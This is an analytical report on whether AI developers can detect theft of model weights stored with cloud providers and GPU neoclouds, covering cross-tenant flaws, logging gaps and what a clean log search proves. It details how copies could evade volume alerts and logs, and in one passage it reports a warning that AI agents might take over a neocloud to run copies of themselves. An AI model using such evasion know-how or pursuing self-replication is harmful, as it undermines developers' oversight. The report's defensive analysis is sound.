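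Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026, and Google gave it the highest severity rating. Google made the bucket names unpredictable in a fix released on 31 March and added the missing ownership check in another on 15 April. The library runs on the customer's side, so customers are protected only once they install the new version.

In this case the stranger didn't need the service identity to get a first copy, because the victim's software delivered the model. The stranger owned the bucket that received it, so the log entry for that delivery would normally belong to the stranger too.

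The prediction identity had the same name as the one in Unit 42's 2024 findings. In the researchers' own test environment, it could still read models from deployments other than the one it was serving. Google's two fixes blocked the attack's entry point, but as Unit 42 describes them, neither limited what the identity could read.

### A complete log of a routine read

A developer may not recognise the theft of its weights even if its log records every read by the hijacked service agent. If the agent normally loads the weights for each new server, the theft adds one more entry with the same identity, file and operation as the routine ones.

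A thief who used the agent's credentials from a computer outside Google would probably leave an unfamiliar network address in the log, but hostile code on the machine that normally loads the model would not. The log also doesn't show what happened to the data after it was read. A developer can compare an employee's access with an approved request, but a service agent doesn't ask for approval before loading a model, so there is no request to compare. Where Google's log includes the original requester, a thief who hijacked a legitimate job might appear under the name of the person who started it.

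The problem is worse once the platform has made its own copy. To serve a model, Vertex AI copies it into a project that Google owns, and Unit 42 took models from there in both *ModeLeak* and *Pickle in the Middle*. The log for the developer's original bucket would record Google's service reading the file at deployment, but not later reads of the copy. If Google logged those reads, its staff would see the prediction identity reading model files, which is what Google created it to do. Access Transparency wouldn't help, because it covers access by Google's staff but not by standard automated systems.

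This is the clearest way so far for a copy to go unnoticed by both companies. The developer can't see the weights being read, and the provider can but has little reason to question it.

### Narrower permissions

The simplest defence is to keep weights in a project where nobody uses any other service. Google then has less reason to create agents there, and the developer can investigate any new one that appears in the log. Unit 42 recommends separating test projects from production and letting very few people deploy models in a project that holds sensitive models.

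A developer can also write a rule that denies Google's service agents access to the weights. Google recommends exempting them from broad deny rules, because services may otherwise stop working. That advice suits an ordinary project, but a developer whose own servers load the weights may not need any Google service to read the bucket.

Vertex AI can't serve a model unless some identity can read its weights, so removing that permission would stop the service. The permission could still be limited to one model. Only Google can set that limit for the default prediction identity, because Google Cloud doesn't let customers change that identity's permissions.

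### Identities the renter chooses

Customers can instead attach an account of their own to a training job or to the container that serves a model. Hostile code in that container would then have only the permissions the customer had chosen. The log is also more useful if each model has its own account, because a read of one model by another model's account is plainly wrong.

This helps only partly, because Vertex AI still uses Google's agent to reach storage for batch inference, in which a model answers many stored requests at once. A customer can also use at most 20 custom accounts per project, region and service. To use one for predictions, the customer must give Google's main service agent administrative rights over it, so anyone who hijacked that agent might be able to access the custom account too.

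Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes a newer option that gives each AI agent its own identity. The agent's credentials work only on the machine meant to use them, so a thief couldn't use them elsewhere. When the agent acts for a user, the log records both the agent and the user. Google Cloud says that workloads don't share these identities by default and that nobody can impersonate them.

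This would be a good defense against the credential theft described in *Double Agents*. It wouldn't stop hostile code running inside the agent from reading any data the agent is permitted to read. Customers also have to select the option when they create an agent, and they can switch off the protection that ties credentials to a machine, though Google strongly discourages this.

### Alerts on unusual volume

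An alert on the number of reads is easy to set up, but a thief can easily evade it. If forty servers load the weights on an average night, one stolen copy raises the total by 2.5%. Suppose the total normally varies between 30 and 50, and the developer sets the alert to trigger above 60 to avoid false alarms. A thief could then take ten complete copies without triggering it, even on the busiest normal night.

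Alerts work much better when the expected number of reads is zero. A service agent for an unrelated product has no reason to read the weights, so its first read should raise an alarm. This is another argument for separate identities, because a shared one mixes suspicious reads with routine ones.

For an identity that does have to load the model, matching its reads to server launches would work better than counting the reads. Retries and failed launches would cause some mismatches, but probably few enough for someone to check. On a managed platform, the developer would need the provider's list of launches to do this.

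Who can apply each defence depends on who owns the project or account that holds the copy.

| Defence | Weights in the developer's own project | Copy in a project or account the provider owns |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Developer, down to the minimum the service needs | Provider |
| Renter-chosen identity | Developer, where the service supports it | Developer for some serving containers; otherwise provider |
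| Alerts on reads | Developer, once it has turned on read logging | Provider |
| Matching reads to server launches | Developer for servers it starts; otherwise it needs the provider's list | Provider |

On Amazon Bedrock, where AWS holds the model in its own accounts, almost everything is in the right-hand column. The developer could negotiate for a separate identity for its model, alerts when anything else reads the file, and regular searches of the logs. AWS's search after the AppSync report suggests that a provider can search its logs thoroughly, at least when researchers have already told it what to look for.

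## Flaws that let one tenant reach another: ChaosDB and the Entra actor tokens

A cross-tenant flaw is a weakness in the systems that a cloud provider's tenants share. Someone with an ordinary account of their own can use it to reach another tenant's data without first getting into that tenant's project, which is where most of the attacks on Vertex AI began.

Researchers have found several flaws in Microsoft's cloud that let one tenant reach another. Two of the most serious were ChaosDB, in 2021, and a flaw in the "actor tokens" of Microsoft's identity service, in 2025. Microsoft fixed both within days and found no sign of earlier abuse. A developer whose weights were exposed by such a flaw would have to decide how far to trust that finding.

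### Why the victim's settings don't help

The provider's systems enforce a renter's firewall rules and permissions. Suppose a developer allows connections to its database only from its own offices, and a gateway run by the provider checks the address of each request. An intruder who takes over the gateway can skip the check, however strict the rule is.

The victim's logs have a similar weakness. The intruder starts in their own account and on the provider's shared machines, where the victim has no logs. Opening the victim's data may create a log entry, but by then the intruder may have a valid credential, so the entry can look like normal use.

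### ChaosDB

Cosmos DB is one of Azure's main database services. In 2019 Microsoft added Jupyter Notebook, a tool for running code and drawing charts, and from February 2021 it switched the tool on for every new account. Wiz, the security company that found the flaw, described it in *ChaosDB*. A series of misconfigurations let a notebook user get into other customers' notebooks and collect their primary keys, which are long-lived passwords that let the holder read, change and delete everything in a Cosmos DB account. Customers who never opened a notebook were exposed too, because Microsoft left the unused tool on for three days before disabling it.

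The flaw gave access to the databases of several thousand customers, including many Fortune 500 companies. Three months later, Wiz's *How we broke the cloud with two lines of code* (2021) added that the researchers had obtained 25 of Microsoft's internal secrets, which let them log in as administrators to more than 100 of the service's management panels. Wiz believed that it had come close to taking over all of Cosmos DB in less than a week, using only six of the secrets, and that no settings could have protected a customer.

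According to the timeline in Wiz's *ChaosDB explained*, the researchers first gained access on 9 August 2021 and reported the flaw on 12 August. By 14 August Microsoft had disabled the notebooks. This stopped further access by that route, but any primary key that somebody had already copied still worked from anywhere on the internet. Microsoft couldn't replace the keys itself, so it emailed customers to ask them to do it.

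Microsoft wrote to about 3,300 customers, according to Reuters' *Researchers, cybersecurity agency urge action by Microsoft cloud database users* (2021). Wiz said these were more than 30% of Cosmos DB's customers and included only those exposed during its week or so of research. It thought many more were at risk, because the flaw had been open for "at least several months, possibly years", and it urged every customer to take precautions. In *Microsoft Azure Cosmos DB Guidance* (2021), the US cybersecurity agency CISA strongly encouraged customers who might have been affected to replace their keys.

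Microsoft first reported no sign that the keys had been taken, then no sign that data had been accessed. Its email said it had "no indication that external entities outside the researcher" had held the keys, as Carrier Management (2021) reported. A day later, Microsoft's *Update on the vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* (2021) stated that its investigation indicated "no customer data was accessed because of this vulnerability" by the researchers or anyone else. The update would have been correct even if a thief had copied some keys in the spring and was saving them for later, and customers would still have been in danger.

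Reuters asked Microsoft whether it had comprehensive logs for the two years of the misconfiguration, or some other way to rule out abuse. Microsoft did not answer directly. A spokesman said it had looked for "all possible activity for current and similar events in the past" and declined to address other questions. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, thought it would be "really hard for them, if not impossible" to rule out earlier use completely. Wiz sells cloud security and so benefits from alarm about the cloud, but Luttwak was well placed to judge because he had developed tools for logging security incidents at Microsoft.

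Only Microsoft could have had a record of someone stealing a key, because the theft would have happened on its machines. If the customer had set up a data-plane log, later use of the key might have appeared there as a request with valid credentials. Wiz's technical account includes part of a configuration file that set one regional cluster to delete several kinds of operational log after 28 days. A log that goes back 28 days covers less than 4% of the two years the flaw existed, though Microsoft may well have kept more useful logs for longer.

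A weights file of several terabytes would normally be kept in file storage rather than in a database like Cosmos DB, but the database might hold records or passwords that would help someone reach the file.

### The Entra actor tokens

Many organisations use Microsoft's Entra ID to manage their staff's accounts and decide who may log in to what. Microsoft calls each organisation's directory of accounts and settings a tenant. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way to get into almost every tenant.

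*One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes actor tokens as undocumented credentials that Microsoft's services use to act for a user in another service. An older interface to Entra ID accepted these tokens but failed to check which tenant they came from. With a token from a test tenant, Mollema could act as any user in any other tenant, except probably those in Microsoft's separate national clouds. These users included Global Admins, who have full control of their organisation's directory. Actor tokens also bypassed login policies, such as those requiring an approved device, so organisations had no setting that would have protected them.

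Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July. Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July and added further restrictions on 6 August. MITRE's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, is numbered CVE-2025-55241 and dated 4 September. Mollema published the details on 17 September.

The evidence an intruder left would have depended on what the intruder did.

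| Action | Log entry for the victim |
|---|---|
| Obtaining an actor token | None, and none in the intruder's tenant either |
| Using it to pose as one of the victim's users | None |
| Reading the directory, including staff details, security policies and recovery keys for encrypted disks | None |
| Changing the directory, for example by adding an administrator | Usually an audit entry, under a real administrator's name |

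The one odd feature of the audit entries was that they paired the administrator's login name with the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange, its email system. Mollema published a search that customers could run to find such entries. Before that, a security analyst would probably have taken them for an administrator's routine work.

The search came out on 17 September, two months after the fix. An organisation that kept these logs for 90 days could look back only to 19 June, so it could check just the last four weeks before the fix. Mollema doesn't say when the flaw began.

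A Global Admin can also take control of the organisation's Azure resources, including its storage. To steal a developer's weights this way, an attacker would have had to make changes as well as read the directory, and those changes would usually have left a log entry. The developer would have had a record of the later read of the weights file only if it had switched on logging for reads. Stealing weights by this route would therefore have been easier to detect than spying on the directory, provided somebody knew what to look for before the logs expired.

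Mollema writes that "based on Microsoft's internal telemetry, they did not detect any abuse". This is a narrower claim than that no abuse happened, and its value depends on what the telemetry recorded, which Mollema doesn't describe. Customers had no log of individual requests to the interface, apart from a very limited preview. Microsoft may have had its own server records showing when one tenant's token opened another tenant's directory. Without such records, its search would have been very unlikely to find an intruder who only read data.

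### What a clean search proves

A search that finds nothing lowers the probability of past abuse, and the size of the drop depends on how likely the search was to find abuse if there was any. Let *e* be the chance, before the search, that somebody had abused the flaw. Let *d* be the chance that such abuse would show up when the provider searched the logs it still had. If the search finds nothing, the chance that somebody abused the flaw anyway is

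e(1 − d) / (e(1 − d) + 1 − e)

The top line is the chance of abuse that the search misses. The bottom line adds the chance that there was no abuse, so it covers every way of getting a clean result. (The formula assumes that the search produces no false alarms and that the provider reports what it finds.)

If 1,000 developers are in the same position and *e* is 5%, thieves have copied the weights of 50 of them. If *d* is 90%, the search exposes 45 of the thefts and misses five, so about 0.5% of the 955 developers with a clean result are victims. If *d* is 30%, the search misses 35 thefts, and a developer with a clean result still has a 3.6% chance of being a victim. If *d* is zero, all 1,000 get a clean result and the chance remains 5%.

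| Chance of abuse before the search (*e*) | After a clean search, *d* = 90% | After a clean search, *d* = 30% | After a clean search, *d* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 3.6% | 5% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 14.9% | 20% |

"No evidence of exploitation" accurately describes every result in the last three columns, so a customer who doesn't know *d* can't tell from that phrase whether the search removed nine-tenths of the risk or none of it.

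These values of *e* are only illustrations. For a randomly chosen customer of a large cloud service, the real figure is probably well below 5%, since an intruder with access to thousands of databases would have little reason to open any particular one. A frontier developer is a much more attractive target, so it shouldn't assume its risk is average.

A customer who doesn't know whether a password was stolen can replace it anyway. This takes little effort, and it was good advice after ChaosDB. A developer can't cancel stolen weights in the same way. It has to accept whatever probability of theft remains, so it has more reason than most customers to want a good estimate of *d*.

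### What a provider would have to publish

*d* is the product of three quantities: the share of the flaw's lifetime that the surviving logs cover, the chance that a theft left an entry in those logs, and the chance that the search recognised the entry. Suppose a flaw was open for 24 months, the provider kept its logs for 12, and abuse was equally likely at any time. The logs then cover 50% of the period. If a theft had an 80% chance of leaving an entry and the search had a 90% chance of recognising it, *d* is 36%. With *e* at 5%, a clean search reduces the chance of past abuse only to 3.3%. Even if the logs recorded every theft in the months they cover and the search recognised every entry, the chance would still be 2.6%, because half of the period would be missing.

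To let outsiders make this estimate, a provider would have to publish:

- **Retention:** when the flaw began and how far back the logs went when the search started.
- **Coverage:** which systems and actions wrote log entries, and in particular whether reads did.
- **Search method:** what pattern the investigators looked for, and how they told an intruder's requests from normal ones.

Microsoft published most of this for a smaller flaw in Cosmos DB's notebooks, known as CosMiss. According to Microsoft (2022), the bug appeared on 12 August 2022, and the company fixed it on 6 October, two days after the security company Orca reported it. An attacker would have had to guess the random identifier of someone's notebook session during the session, which lasted an hour at most. The identifier was 128 bits long, with about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so guessing one would have taken an enormous number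 of requests. Microsoft searched all the logs between those dates for such bursts of guesses and found none.

That search is a convincing way to find attackers who guessed identifiers. It would have missed an attacker who got an identifier another way, such as from a leaked file, but readers can work that out from Microsoft's account. AWS also gave useful detail after the AppSync flaw, when it said its logs went back to the service's launch.

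A provider has a reason not to describe its logs in full, because attackers would learn which actions go unrecorded. This is a good argument for systems still in use but a weaker one for a feature the provider has withdrawn or rebuilt. The provider could give the details to affected customers in confidence, or have an outside auditor check the search. A developer large enough to negotiate its own contract could ask for either in advance.

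### CosmosEscape

In 2026 Wiz disclosed another way into Cosmos DB. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* describes how a query to the researchers' own database could break out of its restricted environment and take control of a gateway shared by many customers. On that gateway the researchers found what they called the Cosmos Master Key, which could fetch the primary key of any account on the service.

The flaw reached further than ChaosDB. It also exposed databases that customers had closed off from the public internet, because the gateway enforced that isolation. Microsoft's Entra ID, Teams and Copilot keep data in Cosmos DB too. An intruder could also have searched a regional directory of accounts by organisation and easily picked out one AI developer among thousands of customers. An intruder who opened only that developer's database would have left far fewer traces than one who copied everything.

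Wiz reported the flaw on 20 November 2025, and Microsoft blocked the entry point two days later. Removing the master key took until July 2026, because Microsoft had to rebuild how the service handled credentials. If somebody had copied the key before November, blocking the entry point alone would not have made the copy useless.

Microsoft said its "extensive reviews of access logs" found no unauthorised activity apart from the researchers' tests. It also said that "no customer data was accessed", a stronger claim than a log review can usually support. InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* (2026) noted that the assurance had "an undefined denominator", because neither company had said when the flaw began or what period the review covered. Microsoft had also issued no security advisory of its own, although it had done so for ChaosDB and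 CosMiss. This fell short of the standard it set in 2022, even though this flaw was much more serious.

InfoQ also describes an argument among practitioners about the shared responsibility model. One complained that no diagram of the model shows a flaw like this, since customers could have done nothing to prevent it. Another replied that this makes it the provider's responsibility. The provider did have to fix the flaw, but it also holds nearly all the evidence about whether anyone used it, and the model gives customers no right to see that evidence. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd suggested that security chiefs ask "how much of our risk model rests on someone else's homework", in SecurityBuzz's *CosmosEscape Flaw Could Have Exposed Every Azure Cosmos DB Account*.

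### Found by researchers and fixed in days

Cloud providers can fairly reply that researchers find most of the flaws the public hears about, and that repairs are fast. Microsoft blocked exploitation of ChaosDB, CosMiss and CosmosEscape within about two days, and of the actor token flaw within three. Wiz itself argued after ChaosDB that customers were lucky the flaw was in a cloud service, because Microsoft could repair it for everyone at once. On companies' own servers, each customer would have had to install a fix. One practitioner quoted by InfoQ thought most organisations patch their own systems worse than a large provider does, so a developer that moved its weights out of the cloud would not necessarily be safer.

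This is a good argument for using a large provider, but it is weak evidence about past abuse. Customers are at risk as soon as a flaw appears, although the two days are counted only from the researchers' report. ChaosDB's misconfiguration had existed for about two years, so an intruder who discovered it at a random moment in that time would have had about a year, on average, before Microsoft closed it.

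The public record also doesn't reliably show how often researchers find such flaws before attackers do, because a state hacking group, unlike researchers, would keep its findings quiet. Hostile groups do get this kind of access. Storm-0558 got it with a stolen signing key, and a customer noticed before Microsoft did. Wiz received $40,000 for reporting ChaosDB, and a thief could plausibly pay far more for a way to reach a frontier model.

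A quick repair can also be incomplete. *Azure's Weakest Link* (Gulbrandsrud, 2026) reports five cross-tenant flaws in a Microsoft service that holds customers' credentials for other systems. They include new routes found after Microsoft had marked the first flaw as fixed. Other providers have this problem too, since AppSync belongs to AWS and testers have found isolation failures at smaller AI clouds.

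Karl Fosaaen of the security firm NetSPI said that discoveries like CosmosEscape are made periodically across cloud services, according to Claims Journal's *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026). Vaisha Bernard of Eye Security, a Dutch firm, said researchers had recently been finding a lot of severe flaws. AI may soon help them find more. Wiz used an early version of Atlas, its AI tool for finding vulnerabilities, in its work on CosmosEscape. Such tools should help providers remove old flaws sooner, though thieves can use them too. They don't show whether anyone exploited a flaw in the years before its discovery, because the only evidence from that period is whatever the provider logged and kept.

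## Rented GPU clusters: tests of 25 AI cloud providers

Neoclouds are newer companies that do little except rent out GPUs. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, by the AI hardware research firm SemiAnalysis, names Crusoe, Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave as the giants, with CoreWeave by far the largest. It also describes many small providers with relatively little experience running data centres.

Frontier developers are among the neoclouds' biggest customers. In April, CoreWeave (2026) announced a multi-year agreement to support the development and deployment of Anthropic's Claude. CoreWeave says nine of the ten leading AI model providers now use its platform. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceX through 2029.

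### Managed clusters and bare metal

Neoclouds divide responsibility for the layers differently from the big three providers, and from each other. CoreWeave's managed service uses Kubernetes, a program that distributes containers across a group of servers. CoreWeave is responsible for the service's operating system, hardware drivers and the software that monitors each server for intruders. CoreWeave uses no hypervisor, but a developer that chooses this service still gives up control of the operating system, which it would patch itself on AWS's EC2.

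CoreWeave also offers bare metal without the managed software. On bare metal, the renter usually has root access, or full administrative control of the server's operating system. Nebius, by contrast, runs customers' work inside virtual machines even when they rent all eight GPUs in a server, according to SemiAnalysis. It manages those machines through a Kubernetes cluster that only Nebius can access, SemiAnalysis reports.

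### What the testers could reach

SemiAnalysis publishes a rating of GPU clouds called ClusterMAX. From April to July 2026, while preparing a new edition, its testers examined 32 clusters at 25 providers. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), published on 30 August, reports the security findings. The testers looked for wrong settings and for flaws that were already public, some for more than three years. They discovered no new flaws.

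The most common exposure the testers describe is of metadata, such as the names of other tenants' machines and projects. They also broke out of containers and gained root access to the host machines. In some cases they could read other tenants' data, including data on services that answered prompts from the public. At one provider, they ran their own code inside another tenant's environment, using a second tenant they owned.

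The exposed information belonged to banks, telecoms companies, universities, research institutions, AI labs and one national intelligence agency. Nanos and colleagues don't report reaching any lab's weights.

The testers ran code across tenants at one provider, which used vCluster, software that gives each tenant what looks like its own Kubernetes cluster. The provider put several tenants' work on the same servers, and much of its software was more than two years out of date. The rules that should have blocked traffic between tenants didn't work, and the program that manages each server was reachable from the internet. The testers found three possible ways into another tenant's environment and built one of them in an afternoon.

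One of the real neighbouring customers was a company selling access to open models, whose weights were already public. If it had been serving a closed model, anyone who rented a machine there could probably have copied the weights.

At another provider, the testers' monitoring dashboard used an access key that could read every tenant's logs and measurements. The provider had separated tenants only in the dashboard's display. The testers could see other tenants' project names, GPU usage, and the size of each directory. A directory of several terabytes is a good clue to where the weights are, though this access would not let a thief copy them.

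### Repairs, and what the results leave out

The testers gave providers 90 days to fix each problem, and none missed the deadline. Nanos and colleagues checked some repairs themselves and accepted the provider's written confirmation of others. The provider that had exposed the intelligence agency fixed the flaw within a week. When providers were slow or hostile, the testers told those providers' customers and investors.

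In the cases of cross-tenant exposure that Nanos and colleagues describe in detail, the provider learned of the problem from the testers. Providers had supplied the clusters for testing, so their staff may have ignored alarms they would otherwise have investigated. But in a real theft, nobody would have told them about the problem. The repairs also don't rule out that someone had exploited the problems earlier.

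The results don't show how common each flaw is, because Nanos and colleagues don say how many of the 25 providers had each one. They also don't name the providers with the worst problems. A test cluster may differ from the one a large customer gets. For example, one provider said it had rushed to hand over the machines before it finished setting them up. The summary of the findings mentions breaking out of virtual machines, but the detailed account covers only containers.

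SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest, since it sells research and consulting, and a dramatic article attracts attention to its rating. Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) published the full rating of 77 providers in *ClusterMAX 3.0* three weeks after the article. Providers care about the result too. CoreWeave's *Building for What's Next* uses the company's top rating as marketing, and one provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword an earlier finding. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected a date.

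The findings have some outside support. In *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), vCluster accepts the findings about the provider that used its software, blames the provider for ignoring its documentation, and says it helped the provider move to a safer design. vCluster isn't neutral either, because it sells the safer design and, as it points out, the ClusterMAX criteria mention its product by name.

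Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, reached a similar conclusion after evaluating several leading neoclouds as a prospective customer. *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) reports that he found only one secure enough for customers' work, and that some of the others "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms".

The big three aren't immune to the simpler problems. Nanos and colleagues found an outdated NVIDIA driver on Microsoft's Azure.

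### What a developer gains and loses on bare metal

A frontier developer that rents whole servers avoids some of these problems. If no other tenant runs programs on the same server, none can reach the weights by breaking out of a container there.

The developer can record which programs open the weights file, as on a virtual machine, and there is no hypervisor with flaws to exploit.

But the developer also loses a barrier that someone else maintains and watches. At several providers, the testers' program escaped from its container and gained root access, but only to a virtual machine, and the testers didn't try to go further. On bare metal, the same escape would have given them root access to the physical server. An intruder with that access can turn off the server's own logs, and no provider software runs beneath the operating system on the main processor to record what happens next.

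This loss matters more for containing an attack than for noticing that someone has read the weights, because a provider such as AWS can't see into a customer's memory anyway.

### Management controllers and firmware

A server's management controller can restart the server with different software, so someone who took over the controller might be able to read any unencrypted weights on the server's disks. At some providers, the testers could reach the network that connects these controllers.

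The developer would probably notice the restart but might take it for a hardware fault. *CoreWeave*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for an earlier edition of the rating, cites Meta's 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. That is nearly eight a day, so one more would not look suspicious.

The same review describes CoreWeave's careful setup for management controllers, which blocks each server's operating system from contacting that server's controller and stops controllers from contacting each other. Very large customers can get access to controllers, but only on their own servers.

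Firmware, the software built into hardware components, is a problem because it can remain after a tenant leaves. A provider can wipe the disks and reinstall the operating system, but this doesn't replace the firmware on the network card.

The risk is greatest with a data processing unit, or DPU, a network card that contains a complete small computer. Neoclouds that follow NVIDIA's standard design use its BlueField DPUs to enforce firewall rules and keep tenants' traffic apart. By default, the card is configured to treat the server's administrator as trusted. That is reasonable in a company's own data centre, but on rented bare metal the administrator is the tenant, whom the card is supposed to restrain.

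NVIDIA offers a "zero-trust" mode that blocks the server from accessing the card's controls. In initial checks at only a handful of providers, Nanos and colleagues found at least one server that still had this access. A hostile tenant there might have been able to change the card's software in a way that lasted after the tenant left. If the next tenant loaded its weights through that card without separate encryption, the altered software could in principle copy them. Nanos and colleagues didn't report finding an altered card.

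CoreWeave checks firmware signatures before it assigns work to a server, according to the earlier review. Nanos and colleagues recommend that providers also reinstall the DPU's software between tenants.

### The network fabric and shared storage

The servers in a GPU cluster exchange data over a fast private network, often a type called InfiniBand. Providers separate tenants on InfiniBand by using partition keys to control which machines can communicate with each other.

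The testers found that two clusters had the wrong keys. On one, they could see 532 machine names and connection points, including those of other customers. On the other, they could see 80 machines, even though their own four couldn't communicate properly with one another. The provider had not kept its customers apart, although being able to see a machine doesn't mean being able to read its memory.

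A badly partitioned private network could let an intruder get around the developer's bandwidth limit. If a limit like Anthropic's applied only to the connection to the outside world, an intruder inside the developer's cluster could send the weights over the private network to another tenant's server without being slowed down.

A thief might not need to move the copied weights out of the data center, because a neocloud has plenty of suitable GPUs that the thief could rent or take over to run the model. Nanos and colleagues report that, after the tests, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever warned of a related possibility, that AI agents might take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves.

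Shared storage is a more direct route, because at some providers the storage servers didn't enforce permissions correctly between tenants. Even properly protected storage can create extra copies. CoreWeave's storage service keeps recently used data on the GPU servers' disks so that programs can load it faster. The earlier review reports speeds above 7 gigabytes per second for each GPU, so a server with eight GPUs could load a terabyte in about 18 seconds, long before most log entries arrived.

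CoreWeave plans a limited release, in the last quarter of 2026, of a feature that keeps the encryption key in the customer's own system. CoreWeave's storage would have to contact that system to unlock the data, so a developer using the feature could keep its own record of each request and cut off access. The customer decides how long each unlocking lasts, and a shorter period gives a fuller record.

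### Which logs reach the renter

CoreWeave has published enough about its logs to show what a renter can see. Its *Support access management* describes an optional feature of its managed service that requires staff to ask the customer's permission before they access a cluster or the physical servers under it. Requests expire after two hours without an answer, and approvals last eight hours. Staff who log in to a physical server normally use an account with administrative rights.

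| Layer | Who can log it | What the renter can get |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Renter, with its own tools; CoreWeave too in the managed service | Its own logs |
| Kubernetes commands | CoreWeave | A copy in real time |
| Staff access | CoreWeave | With the optional feature, approvals in real time and a list of commands on request |
| Network and DPUs | CoreWeave | Possibly some logs, by arrangement with support |
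| Management controllers and firmware | CoreWeave | No standard log listed |
| Reads of stored files | CoreWeave | No standard log listed |

CoreWeave's list of commands is better evidence than Google's Access Transparency or Microsoft's Customer Lockbox provides. If an employee typed a command to copy a weights file, the developer could find it there. But CoreWeave takes up to 24 hours to supply the list, so it would be useful mainly after a theft. CoreWeave keeps these session records for 12 months but does not promise customers that it will keep records of approvals or Kubernetes commands, so a developer needs to save those as they arrive.

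The developer has to negotiate for logs from the lower layers. CoreWeave lets customers forward four types of log themselves, covering its console, its API, Kubernetes commands and Kubernetes events, but they have to ask support whether it can supply "platform logs".

Nebius automatically starts an audit log for each new tenant. According to Nebius' *Audit logs*, the log records significant actions within the customer's own cloud platform. That is useful for catching a stolen password, but the log doesn't record what Nebius does beneath that platform.

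Smaller providers may be much less able to show who accessed a server. At one, the testers learned that a single key held by the provider gave root access to every server in the cluster. If several employees can use that key, a server's login record may show only that someone at the provider logged in, not which employee.

### Operators with read-only access

Nanos and colleagues write that frontier labs rent bare metal clusters, insist on zero-trust policies and generally give the neocloud operator only "read-only access". They don't name the labs, quote a contract or say which systems the operator can read.

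Preventing operators from changing anything helps protect a training run, because they can't sabotage the work or install a hostile program. It does less to protect the weights, because copying a file requires only permission to read it.

An operator can maintain the servers by monitoring temperatures, error counts and network faults, without touching the model, but one who can read the storage or the servers' memory could copy the model. CoreWeave's read-only role for Kubernetes is one example of how to restrict access. It covers most of a cluster's settings but excludes stored passwords and keys.

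The provider also has to repair hardware, restart servers and update firmware, so someone there must have more than read-only access to the lower layers at least some of the time. A developer could reasonably ask the provider to log every use of that access and to send the log somewhere the provider's engineers can't alter it.

Anthropic's plan for its own data centres won't entirely remove this dependence. Forlini reports that outside partners will provide and manage the buildings and lease the computing power to Anthropic.

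### The case for isolation outside the server

Hedgehog and vCluster, which sell networking and cluster software for isolating tenants, responded to the tests by arguing that tenants need separate networks as well as separate software. Hedgehog's *SemiAnalysis Just Field-Tested Our Whitepaper. It Passed. Most Neoclouds Didn't* argues that server- or container-level isolation can't keep tenants separate on GPU infrastructure. vCluster recommends giving each tenant its own servers and network segment.

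The argument is strongest for bare-metal servers. A tenant with root access can change any rule that the server's operating system enforces, so the provider has to enforce the rules somewhere else. CoreWeave does this by putting a BlueField DPU in every server of its managed service. The DPU runs its own operating system, filters the server's traffic and keeps each tenant on a separate network segment. On InfiniBand, CoreWeave also gives each tenant its own partition key.

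Virtual machines are another solution. The container escapes show why an extra barrier is useful, and virtual machines also make it easier to move tenants between servers. But they bring back a hypervisor that the developer can't inspect. vCluster concedes that every isolation layer has had flaws and that operators can misconfigure any of them, which is a good reason to use more than one.

A locked DPU could also provide evidence of a theft. If an intruder takes over a server and erases its logs, the DPU may still have a record of how much data left the server and where it went. That record would be most useful if the provider sent it to the developer, because the developer knows which servers hold the model.

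## Clouds run by a third company or walled off by country

AWS, Microsoft and Google normally run the clouds they design, but in some countries a local company runs a copy of one. A developer whose model ran there would depend on two companies instead of one. Elsewhere the provider runs the cloud region itself but keeps it separate from the rest of its business, or hires local staff to enter commands for foreign engineers who aren't allowed to access the systems.

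Governments are the main reason for these arrangements. China restricts foreign ownership of cloud companies. European governments and regulated businesses worry that US authorities could order an American provider to hand over their data. The US Defense Department bars most foreigners from handling its sensitive data. Providers market many of the European offers as "sovereign" clouds, but Journal du Net's *Comparatif* (2026) warns that they use the same vocabulary for very different approaches.

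### Chinese operators of American clouds

A company needs a telecoms permit to sell cloud services in China, and only locally registered companies with less than 50% foreign investment can apply, according to Microsoft's *Azure Go China Playbook*. Microsoft therefore licenses its technology to a subsidiary of 21Vianet, a Chinese data-centre company, which runs a physically separate copy of Azure. Customers sign contracts with 21Vianet.

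AWS's *Amazon Web Services FAQs* name the Chinese companies Sinnet and NWCD as the operators of its Beijing and Ningxia regions, respectively. AWS supplies both with technology, guidance and expertise. Data Center Knowledge's *AWS Announces New China Region, but AWS Isn’t the Provider* reported that AWS also sold Sinnet the equipment in the Beijing region and said Chinese law stops foreign companies from owning or operating some cloud technology. Ordinary AWS credentials don't work in either region.

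The local operator runs the machines and presumably keeps their logs, but it is less clear whether the American company can read them. A page in the documentation for Azure in China describes how Microsoft's support staff can get temporary access to customer data through Microsoft's corporate login system. Read literally, this means Microsoft still has a way in and would have some record of its use. But the page doesn't mention 21Vianet, the local operator, so Microsoft may have reused its global text. It is also unclear how closely the operators inspect the software they receive from Microsoft and AWS.

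### S3NS and its quarantine for updates

The French company S3NS has described its controls in much more detail. Thales, a French defence and technology group, controls S3NS, and Google is thought to own about 20%, according to the analyst's report *S3NS & Sovereignty* (Patience, 2026). S3NS runs PREMI3NS, a separate copy of Google's cloud. Only S3NS employees operate the service, in data centres in France, according to Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering*.

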